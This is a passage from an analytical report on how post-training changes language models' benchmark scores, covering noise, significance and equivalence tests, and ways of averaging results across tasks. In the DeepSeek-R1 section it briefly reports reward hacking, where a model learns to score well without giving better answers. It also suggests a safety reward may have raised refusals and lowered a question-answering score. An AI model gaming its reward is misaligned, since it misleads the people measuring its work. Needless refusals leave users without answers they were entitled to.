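R1-Zero and Dev1 were trained from the same base model and have almost the same average score, but Dev1 is 25 points better at following instructions and 30 points worse at olympiad mathematics. DeepSeek describes the loss as a partial degradation in reasoning, most notable on AIME, although the CNMO score fell considerably further. It attributes this to the small number of conversational examples. Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero, so the comparison does not show one model before and after a training step. DeepSeek had also not yet given Dev1 the reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero good at mathematics.

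Later training recovered most of the earlier losses. The final R1 scores higher than R1-Zero by 1.9 points on AIME and by an average of 11.5 points across the 20 tests, but it still scores 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA-Diamond.

The training stage from Dev3 to R1 is closer to preference tuning. It combined rewards for correct reasoning with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek's V3 model, not people, judged helpfulness for these rewards. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers.

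Only three of the 20 scores fell in this step, two of them by just 0.2 points. The third, Chinese SimpleQA, fell from 66.9 to 63.7 even though its English counterpart rose by 5.2. The safety reward may have caused this drop. The score counts only correct answers, so a model that declines more questions will lose points even if it knows as much as before. The published scores don't separate refusals from errors. In its summary of this stage, DeepSeek highlights the gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard and doesn't mention the drop on Chinese SimpleQA. The ArenaHard gain is less surprising because V3 judged the answers for the helpfulness reward using ArenaHard's prompt format.

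DeepSeek acknowledges that one of its training choices slightly lowered performance. During reinforcement learning, it rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in a single language. Separate experiments showed the drop, but the company kept the reward because it makes the reasoning easier for people to read.

Some losses are in abilities that the usual tests don't measure. Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3*, a small open model, on an extra 100 billion tokens so that it could handle longer texts. After preference tuning, the developers blended the model's parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint that was good at long texts, in a ratio of nine to one. The blend recovered the base model's score on RULER, a long-text benchmark, for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Post-training had evidently weakened this skill, though we can't tell from the recovery which stage caused the loss. Meanwhile,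 preference tuning raised scores on instruction-following tests such as IFEval by 15 to 20 points, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's training guide.

### Higher averages, similar spread

The next table puts these results beside InstructGPT's. The spread is the standard deviation of the per-task changes.

| Model and training | Tests | Mean change | Spread | Largest gain | Largest loss |
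|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B, GPT-3 to PPO-ptx, zero-shot | 8 | −1.2 | 6.1 | +10.5 | −12.3 |
| GPT-J, SFT on preferred answers, zero-shot | 22 | −0.1 | 0.8 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 12 | +4.1 | 7.3 | +21.1 | −5.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 12 | +3.6 | 7.6 | +23.3 | −5.4 |
| Tülu 3 405B, DPO | 10 | +2.2 | 6.0 | +19.4 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, final stage | 20 | +4.2 | 6.3 | +25.5 | −3.2 |
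| Qwen3-32B, last two stages | 12 | +6.9 | 7.8 | +22.2 | −2.7 |

The spread is nearly the same for every model except GPT-J. After InstructGPT, the average change rose from slightly below zero to well above it, and the worst result rose with it. In the later models, the unevenness comes mainly from very large gains on a few tests of chat, instructions and tool use. A small fall elsewhere barely changes the average. Even if Qwen3-32B had lost 20 points on LiveCodeBench instead of 2.7, its mean change would still have been +5.5.

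The rows are not strictly comparable because their starting models and tests differ. InstructGPT's changes are measured from a base model, Tülu 3's from an SFT model, and Qwen3's from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's suite had no chat test, and chat tests produced the largest gains in four of the five later rows that have a wide spread. Removing two chat tests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, lowers DeepSeek-R1's mean gain in the final stage from 4.2 to 2.3 points.

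### How much do base models gain?

Comparisons that start from an SFT model leave out the largest benefit of post-training, the ability to answer questions at all. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions about language and literature, each with an ideal answer. One question asks what a speaker implies by the ambiguous reply "Drop the lore man". Experts scored the answers of 17 models.

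On the 222 questions used for the main comparison, DeepSeek V3 earned 40.5% of the available points and its base model 2.7%. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter instruction model earned 34.9% and its base model 2.5%. A base model would be close to useless to anyone who wants a passage explained. Foster and colleagues resampled the questions to see how much the gap depended on their selection, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek's gain ran from 33 to 43 points. Both models' gains are larger than any loss in the later models' stage-by-stage tables.

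It is less clear how much of the gain is new knowledge. Foster and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, and without them a base model may simply continue the text instead of answering. They also allowed the base models shorter answers than the tuned ones, and the prompt formats differed. Human scorers could see each model's name, which may have influenced them. Foster and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to training.

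Other results on language also suggest that a model's measured ability depends on how it is tested. Foster and colleagues cite MultiBLiMP, which tests grammar in 101 languages by comparing the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect sentences, without asking for an explanation. Instruction tuning can lower scores on this test, so a model may become slightly worse at telling which sentence is grammatical even as it gets much better at discussing language.

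The gains were also uneven. The two base models scored zero on at least 97% of the individual skills judged in each broad area, so the tuned models' results roughly show what post-training made available. The twelve open models with post-training earned full credit on 47% of the skills in logic but only 27% in textual interpretation. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds skills piecemeal. The scores fit that conclusion, although the questions in one area may have been harder.

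More post-training didn't always help. Mistral's reasoning model scored 29.7%, about 5 points below the instruction model. In a second run with reworded questions and an AI judge, it trailed by 8.6 points, but over a third of its outputs contained no readable answer. With those outputs excluded, it scored slightly higher than the instruction model on the questions where it gave at least one readable answer. Missing answers can therefore account for the deficit in the second run, but not in the first, where the reasoning model left no answers blank.

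### What developers disclose

A table of scores by stage shows only the losses that the developer chose to test for. To look for others, outsiders need the checkpoints from before and after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI releases these for its main models, and it has published stage results for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 (in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025) and Olmo 3. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026), a study of how alike language models are, uses Olmo 3 7B and the then two-year-old Tülu 3 8B partly because all their post-training checkpoints are public.

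Other developers have disclosed only part of the evidence. The Qwen team published its stage results for Qwen3-32B, including the unflattering ones, but as Ettinger and colleagues point out, it did not release that model's base version. Outsiders therefore can't compare the base and finished models on a new test, and they can't repeat the team's three private tests. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF, but it did not release the base model, so others have only the comparison on the exams OpenAI chose.

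Research on the strongest models has the same gap. Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol took the top three places on LALA, but Foster and colleagues tested only the finished versions. The scores show which questions these models still get wrong, but not whether post-training made any of those answers worse, because there are no base-model scores to compare them with.

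## Which differences between tasks are real, and which are noise?

A model's score on a test depends partly on luck. A different set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different score, and so would a second attempt at the same ones if the model picks its words partly at random. So the model will seem to get better or worse at some tasks even if training changed nothing. GPT-4's exam results show how hard it can be to tell this noise from a real loss.

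### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the model after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from 28 exams. These range from the SAT and Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take, to sommelier theory tests. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI says this suggests that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

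The individual scores changed much more than the average. Fifteen fell and thirteen rose. The largest loss was 13.3 points, in AP Microeconomics, and the largest gain was also 13.3 points, in AP Chemistry. These two changes alone do not establish that RLHF made GPT-4 worse at economics or better at chemistry.

The exams have so few questions that it is doubtful the score differences are real. OpenAI lists the number of questions in a separate table on whether exam questions had leaked into the training data. The microeconomics exam has 30 questions, so the tuned model got four fewer right than the base model. The chemistry exam has 60, and the tuned model got eight more right.

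### How far can chance move a score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Suppose a model would answer a share p of that pool correctly, and each answer scores 1 or 0. The variance of a single score is then p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and p:

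SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If luck affects the scores before and after training independently, the two variances add up. With p_1 as the score before training and p_2 as the score after it, the standard error of the per-task change is

SE(d) = √( [ p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) ] / n )

For AP Microeconomics, the standard errors of the two scores are 5.5 and 7.7 points, and the standard error of the change is 9.5. The loss of 13.3 points is therefore 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. By the usual convention, a change must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, because chance alone produces a change that large 5% of the time.

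The next table gives the same calculation for six of the exams. The standard errors are calculated from the published scores and question counts; OpenAI did not report them.

| Exam | Questions | Base | After RLHF | Change | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0 | 76.7 | −13.3 | 9.5 | −1.4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3 | 71.7 | +13.3 | 8.6 | +1.5 |
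| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0 | 32.0 | +12.0 | 12.3 | +1.0 |
| USNCO (chemistry olympiad) | 60 | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.7 | 9.0 | +1.3 |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 77.9 | 74.7 | −3.2 | 1.8 | −1.7 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8 | 77.1 | +2.3 | 3.1 | +0.7 |

The 3.2-point loss on the medical test is the best supported, although the loss in microeconomics was larger, at 13.3 points. None of the 28 changes reaches 1.96 standard errors.

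Many small changes could still add up to evidence that RLHF affected the exams differently. To test this, divide each change by its standard error, square the result and add up all 28 squares:

X² = (d_1 / SE_1)² + (d_2 / SE_2)² + … + (d_28 / SE_28)²

If nothing really changed, each square would average about 1, so the sum would be about 28. Under the chi-square distribution with 28 degrees of freedom, it would exceed 41.3 only 5% of the time. The sum for GPT-4's exams is about 22, so by this test the spread between exams is slightly narrower than chance would produce on average.

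### Comparing answers question by question

That calculation treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. This shared difficulty affects both scores in the same way and largely cancels out in the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the correlation ρ between the two models' scores on the same questions:

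SE(d) = √( SE_1² + SE_2² − 2ρ × SE_1 × SE_2 )

If ρ is 0, this is the earlier formula. If ρ is 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by about half, so the sum for GPT-4's exams rises to about 43. Chance would produce a sum that large only 3% to 4% of the time. The result becomes significant at the 5% level when ρ is just below 0.5. The same published scores can therefore look like noise or like evidence of uneven effects, depending on ρ, which OpenAI's tables don't include.

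A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the variance of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies. A base model and its tuned version might agree more often than a typical pair, which would make the sum even larger. The approximation is rough for short exams with scores near 100%, such as AP Biology, where the base model missed one question out of 60. Settling the matter would require the results for each question.

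With those results, evaluators could use an exact version of McNemar's test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends for comparing two versions of a model. The test uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. Let b be the number that only the original model answered correctly, and c the number that only the changed model did. If the change did no harm, each of these b + c questions was equally likely to count toward b or c. The test calculates the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

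AP Microeconomics has the largest loss in OpenAI's table, with b − c = 4. The evidence of a loss would be strongest if b were 4 and c were 0, but four fair coins all land heads 6.25% of the time. If b were 7 and c were 3, the equivalent would be at least seven heads in ten tosses, which happens about 17% of the time. The loss therefore can't reach the 5% significance level by itself, whatever the individual answers were.

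On the medical test, however, the tuned model got about 34 fewer questions right out of 1,080. If the two models differed on 400 questions, chance would produce a loss that large about 5% of the time. If they differed on only 200, the figure would be about 1%. Comparing the two models' answers, which OpenAI has had since 2023, would show how seriously to take this loss.

Sometimes researchers have the answers they need for a paired test but can't match them by problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on the limits of extended reasoning, tested models on 5,000 problems under different conditions. It concludes that two of these conditions were equivalent, but calls this only suggestive because the researchers had not linked the answers to each problem across conditions. A paired test would have needed no further model runs.

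### The worst of many tasks

Even if no task changed, one would still have the worst result. With 28 exams and no real changes, there is a 76% chance that at least one result will be statistically significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95^28, if the exams are independent). On average, the worst result will be about two standard errors below zero. A developer who picks the largest loss from a long list and tests only that one will therefore usually find something that looks alarming.

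The largest changes in points also tend to come from the shortest tests. In GPT-4's table, scores on the four exams with 296 or more questions changed by at most 3.2 points, while scores on seven of the 24 shorter exams changed by more than 8. We would expect this pattern if chance caused most of the variation. So when a table mixes long and short tests, it is risky to conclude from the raw changes that losses are concentrated in a few tasks.

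The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 28 exams, a change must exceed about 3.1 standard errors. Even if the correlation is 0.5, no exam reaches that threshold, and the largest change, on the medical test, is about 2.5 standard errors. The correction also makes real losses harder to detect, particularly when a suite contains many small tests.

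Kübler and colleagues designed a test to detect a loss on a single task. They express the loss on each task in standard errors and take the largest. Then they simulate the whole suite many times, assuming that nothing got worse, and count how often the largest simulated loss is at least as big. This accounts for having searched for the worst task. In their simulations, this test was more sensitive than the others when only one task had gotten worse. Pooling the questions from all tasks worked better when the loss was widespread.

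The team tried both methods on compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored only 0.11 points lower than the original over six benchmarks with 25,282 questions. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, so chance alone would produce a loss at least that large 21% of the time. The test of the largest loss gave a p-value of 0.014. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have missed this evidence of a loss. The evidence is not very strong, because the team tested six compressed versions of this model and one of them could well produce a p-value that low by luck.

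### Large tests and small ones

InstructGPT's biggest losses are much larger than sampling error. DROP and SQuADv2 have roughly ten thousand questions each, so by the simple formula the standard error of a change is about 0.6 points. PPO-ptx's zero-shot loss of 12.3 points on DROP is more than 20 standard errors.

That overstates the certainty, because the questions are not independent. DROP asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller counts 9,622 questions in his version of the test but only 588 groups of related ones. Allowing for the groups roughly tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's DROP score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

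If the standard errors for InstructGPT are also three times as large, the DROP loss is still about 7 standard errors, and PPO's 20.6-point loss on SQuADv2 is about 11. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain either loss. PPO-ptx's 4.5-point loss on SQuADv2 is about 2.4 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence after searching eight tasks for losses. PPO's 5.7-point loss on WSC, which has far fewer questions, is less than one standard error and may be noise.

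These standard errors apply to one pair of trained models. They don't measure how much the losses would vary if the developers repeated the training with a different random seed.

Many tests in the later reports have too few questions to distinguish the changes they record from noise. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Wang estimates that for models that solve about half of them, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant, or 8 points if evaluators account for both models answering the same problems. The threshold is lower for models with very high scores, but the 2.3 points that Tülu 3 8B lost on HumanEval after DPO amount to fewer than four problems. The opposite changes in the 8B and 405B models' code scores may be noise. HumanEval+ showed the same pattern, but it reuses the same problems, so it is not independent confirmation.

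Under plausible assumptions, including a correlation of 0.5, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 970 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. This figure applies when the score for each question contains no randomness, as when evaluators use the probability that the model gives to the correct option. If each model instead writes one answer per question, with some randomness, the test needs about 3,900 questions.

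Repeating the test often takes less work than writing thousands of questions. Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, but Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in comparisons between two models. On HumanEval, combining pairing with averaging can lower the smallest significant difference to between 2 and 4 points. In Miller's example, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

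OpenAI ran each of the final exams only once for GPT-4's official scores, with some randomness in the answers. Its tables give some indication of the resulting noise because they list two scores for the tuned model on each exam, one from a text-only run and one from a run that included any images. The multiple-choice section of AP English Literature had no images, yet the model scored 69.1% on one run and 72.7% on the other, a difference of two questions. On AP Psychology and AP English Language, which had no images either, the scores differ by one question each. Most likely, the model answered a few questions differently between runs.

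### How to show that a change is small

A test with very few questions will almost never show a statistically significant change, even if the model has become much worse, so a non-significant change is not enough to call a task unharmed. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result may mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or only that the data are too poor to reveal one.

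An equivalence test can tell these apart. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, Δ, below which a change would be too small to matter. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out a true loss of Δ or more, and the other a true gain of Δ or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the scores equivalent within that margin. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

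−Δ < d − 1.645 × SE(d) and d + 1.645 × SE(d) < Δ

The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, combines this with the ordinary test for a difference, which gives four possible verdicts.

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval not inside the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly different from zero | Real but negligible | Real, and possibly large enough to matter |
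| Not significantly different from zero | Equivalent | Undecided |

For GPT-4's exams, the standard error of the average change is about 1.5 points if the two models' answers are independent, which gives a 90% interval from roughly −2 to +3. This interval is well within a margin of 5 points, so the result supports OpenAI's conclusion for average performance on these exams.

If the base and tuned models' answers are independent, none of the 28 individual exams shows a statistically significant change. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, only AP Psychology and the Introductory Sommelier test do. For AP Microeconomics, the interval without pairing runs from about −29 to +2 points, so the data are compatible with either a large loss or a small gain. For most subjects, it is unclear from these data whether tuning changed GPT-4's score.

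This example is only an illustration, because it uses a margin chosen long after OpenAI published the scores, and a margin chosen afterwards can easily be made just wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results could satisfy, and rightly describes these as limits on the size of an effect, not as findings of equivalence. Yuan avoided the problem by fixing a 5-point margin before the main experiment on preference tuning.

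The conclusion can also depend on the margin chosen. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, a 2026 study of software that chooses which model should handle a task, compared one such program's choices with choices that ignored the task's content. It found the results equivalent within 5 percentage points on one of four benchmarks, WebArena, but inconclusive with a margin of 3. The baseline succeeded on only about 15% of WebArena tasks, so a 5-point loss would have removed about a third of its successes. A margin of a few points can therefore be very loose on a hard test, even if it seems strict on an easy one.

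With enough questions, a change can be statistically significant and still fall inside the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four of the twelve models in its equivalence test. None exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10, so *NOLLI* treats the scores in the two languages as practically equivalent. Someone choosing a model for Korean users might reasonably want a smaller margin.

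Tighter margins need much larger tests. By Lakens's formula and Wang's rule of thumb, if a model gets half the questions right, a test needs about 860 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 2,400 for 3 points, even if training changed nothing. Few of the benchmarks in a typical suite are large enough to rule out a small loss on a single task.

### False losses from the test setup

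Standard errors only measure random variation. If a test is biased against one model, adding more questions will make the false difference look more certain. For example, InstructGPT's zero-shot loss on DROP is too large to be explained by chance, but most of it disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

GPT-4's microeconomics result may have a similar problem. The tuned model's scores in the before-and-after table match those from its text-only runs, in which OpenAI replaced each image with a meaningless file name. For instance, its 67.5% on the quantitative section of the GRE converts to the 157 points that OpenAI lists for the text-only run. When the tuned model could see the images, its microeconomics score rose from 76.7% to 90.0%, the same as the base model's score. OpenAI notes that on the statistics exam, the model often failed by replying that it could not answer because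 there was no graph. If the base model guessed in such cases, it would sometimes have been right by luck, and the tuned model would have lost points for a sensible reply.

The way evaluators extract an answer can also affect the score. For most exams, OpenAI took the model's choice of letter from its written explanation, but for some text-only runs, including AP Chemistry, it asked the model for a letter in a separate step. OpenAI discovered this mismatch after the tests and believed it had little effect. It also found an error that cut off long answers on two mathematics exams, fixed it, and reran both exams.

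Other teams have seen far larger errors. Kübler and colleagues dropped a mathematics benchmark for Llama 3.3 70B because a parsing mismatch left even the original model with a score near zero. A compressed version of the same model appeared to lose 39 points over the remaining benchmarks. The loss was much smaller when they ran the model with different software, and they suspect a bug in the first program. In Yuan's experiment, an apparent collapse on one task vanished when the scoring accepted correct answers in a slightly different form.

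Comparisons also go wrong when one model gets more attempts than the other. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, a measure called pass@8. Researchers sometimes report pass@8 for a tuned model and a single-attempt score for the base model. The extra attempts can then create an apparent gain or hide a loss.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested published reasoning models with the same answer checker and the same family of prompts, averaging 32 separate attempts at each problem. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9 on AIME 2024, compared with a published score of 46.7. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B scored 8.7 points lower than published on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, and 6.4 points higher on AMC 2023. Anyone comparing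 the two teams' scores for Nemotron would see a large loss on one task and a large gain on another, although nobody had trained the model further.

Tu and colleagues found that the random seed and the settings for generating answers could alone move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points, more than the 2.4 points Qwen3-32B lost on AIME'24 in its last two training stages. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the same problems can affect tests of preference tuning. When a language model judges the answers, they recommend scoring the same answers with several differently worded instructions to the judge. Developers could do this before crediting preference tuning with a gain on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

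## How does the way of averaging change the answer?

Even when every score is sound, the way they are averaged can change the result. InstructGPT's table gives zero-shot scores on eight language tasks for GPT-3 and the 175B PPO-ptx model. Depending on how those sixteen scores are averaged, the change from GPT-3 to PPO-ptx is a loss of 3.7 points or a gain of 0.1. The score on DROP fell by 12.3 points, or 45%, regardless of which average is used.

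### One set of scores, several averages

The task average adds up the eight changes and divides by eight. With the tasks in the order HellaSwag, WSC, RTE, SST, QuAC, SQuADv2, DROP and French to English, that is

(2.60 − 0.90 + 10.50 + 0.20 − 0.95 − 4.45 − 12.30 − 4.64) / 8 = −9.94 / 8 = −1.2

The pooled average first multiplies each change d_i by n_i, the number of items in the test:

(n_1 d_1 + … + n_8 d_8) / (n_1 + … + n_8) = −154,930 / 41,510 = −3.7

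The median change is −0.9, rounded from the midpoint of the two middle values, −0.95 and −0.90. The mean relative change, which is the average of each change divided by GPT-3's score on that task, is −5.6%. In that average, DROP counts as −45% and RTE as +19%.

The table adds the few-shot scores and some other methods, which the rest of this section explains.

| Way of averaging | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
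|---|---|---|
| Task average | −1.2 | +1.6 |
| Task average without RTE | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| Pooled average | −3.7 | +0.6 |
| Median | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Mean of the middle half | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Mean relative change | −5.6% | +2.1% |
| Change in the geometric mean | −7.5% | +1.7% |
| Task average, rescaled for chance | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Task average, measured from SFT | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Tasks on which PPO-ptx beats GPT-3 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

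### How much should each task count?

A task average gives every task equal weight, whatever its size. RTE has 277 questions and DROP has 9,536, so one RTE question counts as much as 34 DROP questions. The tuned model answered about 29 more RTE questions correctly than GPT-3 did, and in the task average those answers offset 85% of the loss on DROP. In the few-shot results, including RTE changes the average from a slight loss to a gain of 1.6 points.

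Small tests also make the task average noisy. Assuming independent questions, its standard error is about one point, and nearly all of that comes from WSC and RTE. Chance could therefore explain the zero-shot change of −1.2, but not the DROP loss.

Pooling gives every question the same weight, which makes the result less noisy. But the four largest tests then get 93% of the weight, and their size reflects how many questions people were able to write, not how much the skill matters. If PPO-ptx had failed every WSC question, the pooled average would have dropped by only another 0.2 points. Pooling also doesn't quite fit translation, because BLEU is calculated over a whole set of sentences, not averaged from sentence scores. In this case, the result is −3.7 with or without translation.

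Equal weighting also depends on what counts as one task. QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP all test reading comprehension, so one could average their scores first and count the group as one task. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for ranking models, offers this kind of group weighting as an option. Counting reading comprehension as one task out of six changes the zero-shot average from −1.2 to +0.3, even though the individual scores stay the same. Neither way of counting is obviously wrong.

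The same choice exists inside a benchmark. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual post-training, reports that on the reading test XQuAD a model gained 11.7 points in English and lost 19.3 in Indic languages. Weighting the two results equally gives an average loss of 3.8 points.

The median and the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, keep one extreme task from dominating. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, compared these summaries for programs that learn to play video games. They warn that a few outlying games can dominate a mean, and that a median would stay the same even if a program scored zero on nearly half of the games. They recommend the interquartile mean.

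That advice makes sense if extreme scores are mostly flukes. It is wrong for finding concentrated losses, because the interquartile mean leaves out the bottom quarter of the changes, which is where those losses are. If PPO-ptx had scored zero on DROP, its loss there would have been 27.5 points. The median and interquartile mean of the changes would have stayed the same, while the task average would have dropped to −3.1.

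### Points, percentages and mixed units

Averaging accuracy, F1 and BLEU treats their points as interchangeable, even though a point of BLEU doesn't correspond to one question in a hundred, as a point of accuracy does.

InstructGPT's published table lists accuracies as fractions, such as 0.781, and F1 and BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. Someone who averaged the columns as printed would wrongly get an average change of −2.8, because the 10.5-point gain on RTE would be counted as 0.105.

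Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give an invented example with three systems and six tasks, in which lower numbers are better. System C comes first on three tasks but has the worst total, because the numbers on one task run from 10 to 15 while most of the others are below 5. They add that rescaling every metric to the same range would not solve the problem, since a point may still be much harder to gain on one task than on another.

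Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that the size of a point is arbitrary. If some of a test's correct answers are replaced with random ones, the better model is still expected to score higher, but the gap between models shrinks, so the test has less influence on the average. If half of DROP's reference answers were random, PPO-ptx's loss would shrink to about 6 points and the task average to −0.5. Labelling errors therefore reduce a test's weight in the average without anyone choosing to reduce it.

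Expressing each change as a percentage of the starting score removes the units. A loss of 12.3 points then counts for more on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, than it would on SST, where it scored 89.8. This method assumes that losing the same share of any score is equally bad. It also treats rises and falls unevenly. If a score drops from 40 to 20 and then returns to 40, the changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% even though the score ends where it started.

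Relative changes can also mislead when guessing earns points. GPT-3 scored 56.3 on RTE, a test with two possible answers, so it was only 6.3 points above chance. Tuning raised its score by 19%, which is a 167% increase in the points above chance.

Hugging Face corrects for guessing on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the formula:

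normalized score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

with anything below chance set to 0. A score of 60 on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, becomes 46.7. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why this can reverse a ranking. Model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-choice test, and model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages favour A, 26 to 25. After normalization they favour B, 5 to 2, because neither model did meaningfully better than guessing on the two-choice test.

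For InstructGPT, correcting for guessing doubles the changes on two-choice tests and increases those on HellaSwag, which has four choices, by a third. The RTE gain becomes 21 points, the DROP loss stays at 12.3, and the average change across tasks becomes +0.1. But this average depends on what counts as guessing. About half of the questions in SQuADv2 have no answer in the passage, so a model that always replied "Not in background" would score about 50. Using 50 as the guessing baseline for that test brings the average back down to −0.5.

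On the same leaderboard, Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked second overall with an average of 36.7, but its normalized GPQA score was 4.9, compared with 19.7 for its base model. Its raw GPQA accuracy was about 11 points lower than the base model's, at just under 29%. A reader who looked only at the ranking would miss this concentrated loss. Hugging Face asks whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning damaged the model's expert knowledge.

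One can also average the percentage change in errors, counted as points short of 100. *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak, reports relative error reduction alongside the plain average. One more point removes a fifth of the remaining errors on a task where models score 95, but only a twenty-fifth on a task where they score 75. On this measure, the errors of PPO-ptx grew by 0.5% on average. The 12.3-point loss on DROP looks much milder, because GPT-3 already missed 72.5 points and the loss increases that by 17%. The method assumes that a score of 100 is achievable, which is untrue for BLEU because two good translators rarely choose the same words.

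Losses on hard tasks look large when measured by relative change, while losses on easy tasks look large when measured by error reduction. An account of how ability produces scores might settle which measure is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Scores barely change while a benchmark is far too hard for a model, rise steadily when the difficulty is about right, and level off when it is too easy. A one-point change in score near either end of the curve therefore reflects a larger change in ability than a one-point change in the middle, so a model could lose ability with little visible effect on its score on a very easy or very hard test.

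Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks and gives more weight to the more informative ones. The index is meant to measure broad capability, not to reveal a loss on a specific skill or task.

### Averages that penalize weak spots

In an ordinary mean, a strong result can make up for a weak one point for point. Other means allow less of this. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arranges them in one family:

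M_p = [ (x_1^p + … + x_K^p) / K ]^(1/p)

where x_1 to x_K are a model's scores. The ordinary mean has p = 1. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the K scores and takes the K-th root. The harmonic mean has p = −1, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Here is the whole family on InstructGPT's zero-shot scores:

| Mean | GPT-3 | PPO-ptx | Change |
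|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 58.9 | 57.7 | −1.2 |
| Geometric (p → 0) | 55.2 | 51.0 | −4.1 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 51.2 | 42.6 | −8.6 |
| Lowest score | 27.5 | 15.2 | −12.3 |

*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, uses the geometric mean for this reason. Its example compares a system that scores 0.6 on all three requirements with one that scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both have an ordinary mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335. The geometric mean also suits tasks scored in different units, because multiplying one task's scores by a constant doesn't affect the percentage change in the geometric mean.

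However, these means give more weight to low scores, which aren't necessarily where the largest losses are. DROP happened to be both GPT-3's lowest score and PPO-ptx's largest loss. If PPO-ptx had lost the same 12.3 points on SST instead, the loss would have lowered the geometric mean by about 2%, compared with 7% for the loss on DROP, and the lowest score would not have changed. Translation also has extra influence merely because BLEU scores tend to be low.

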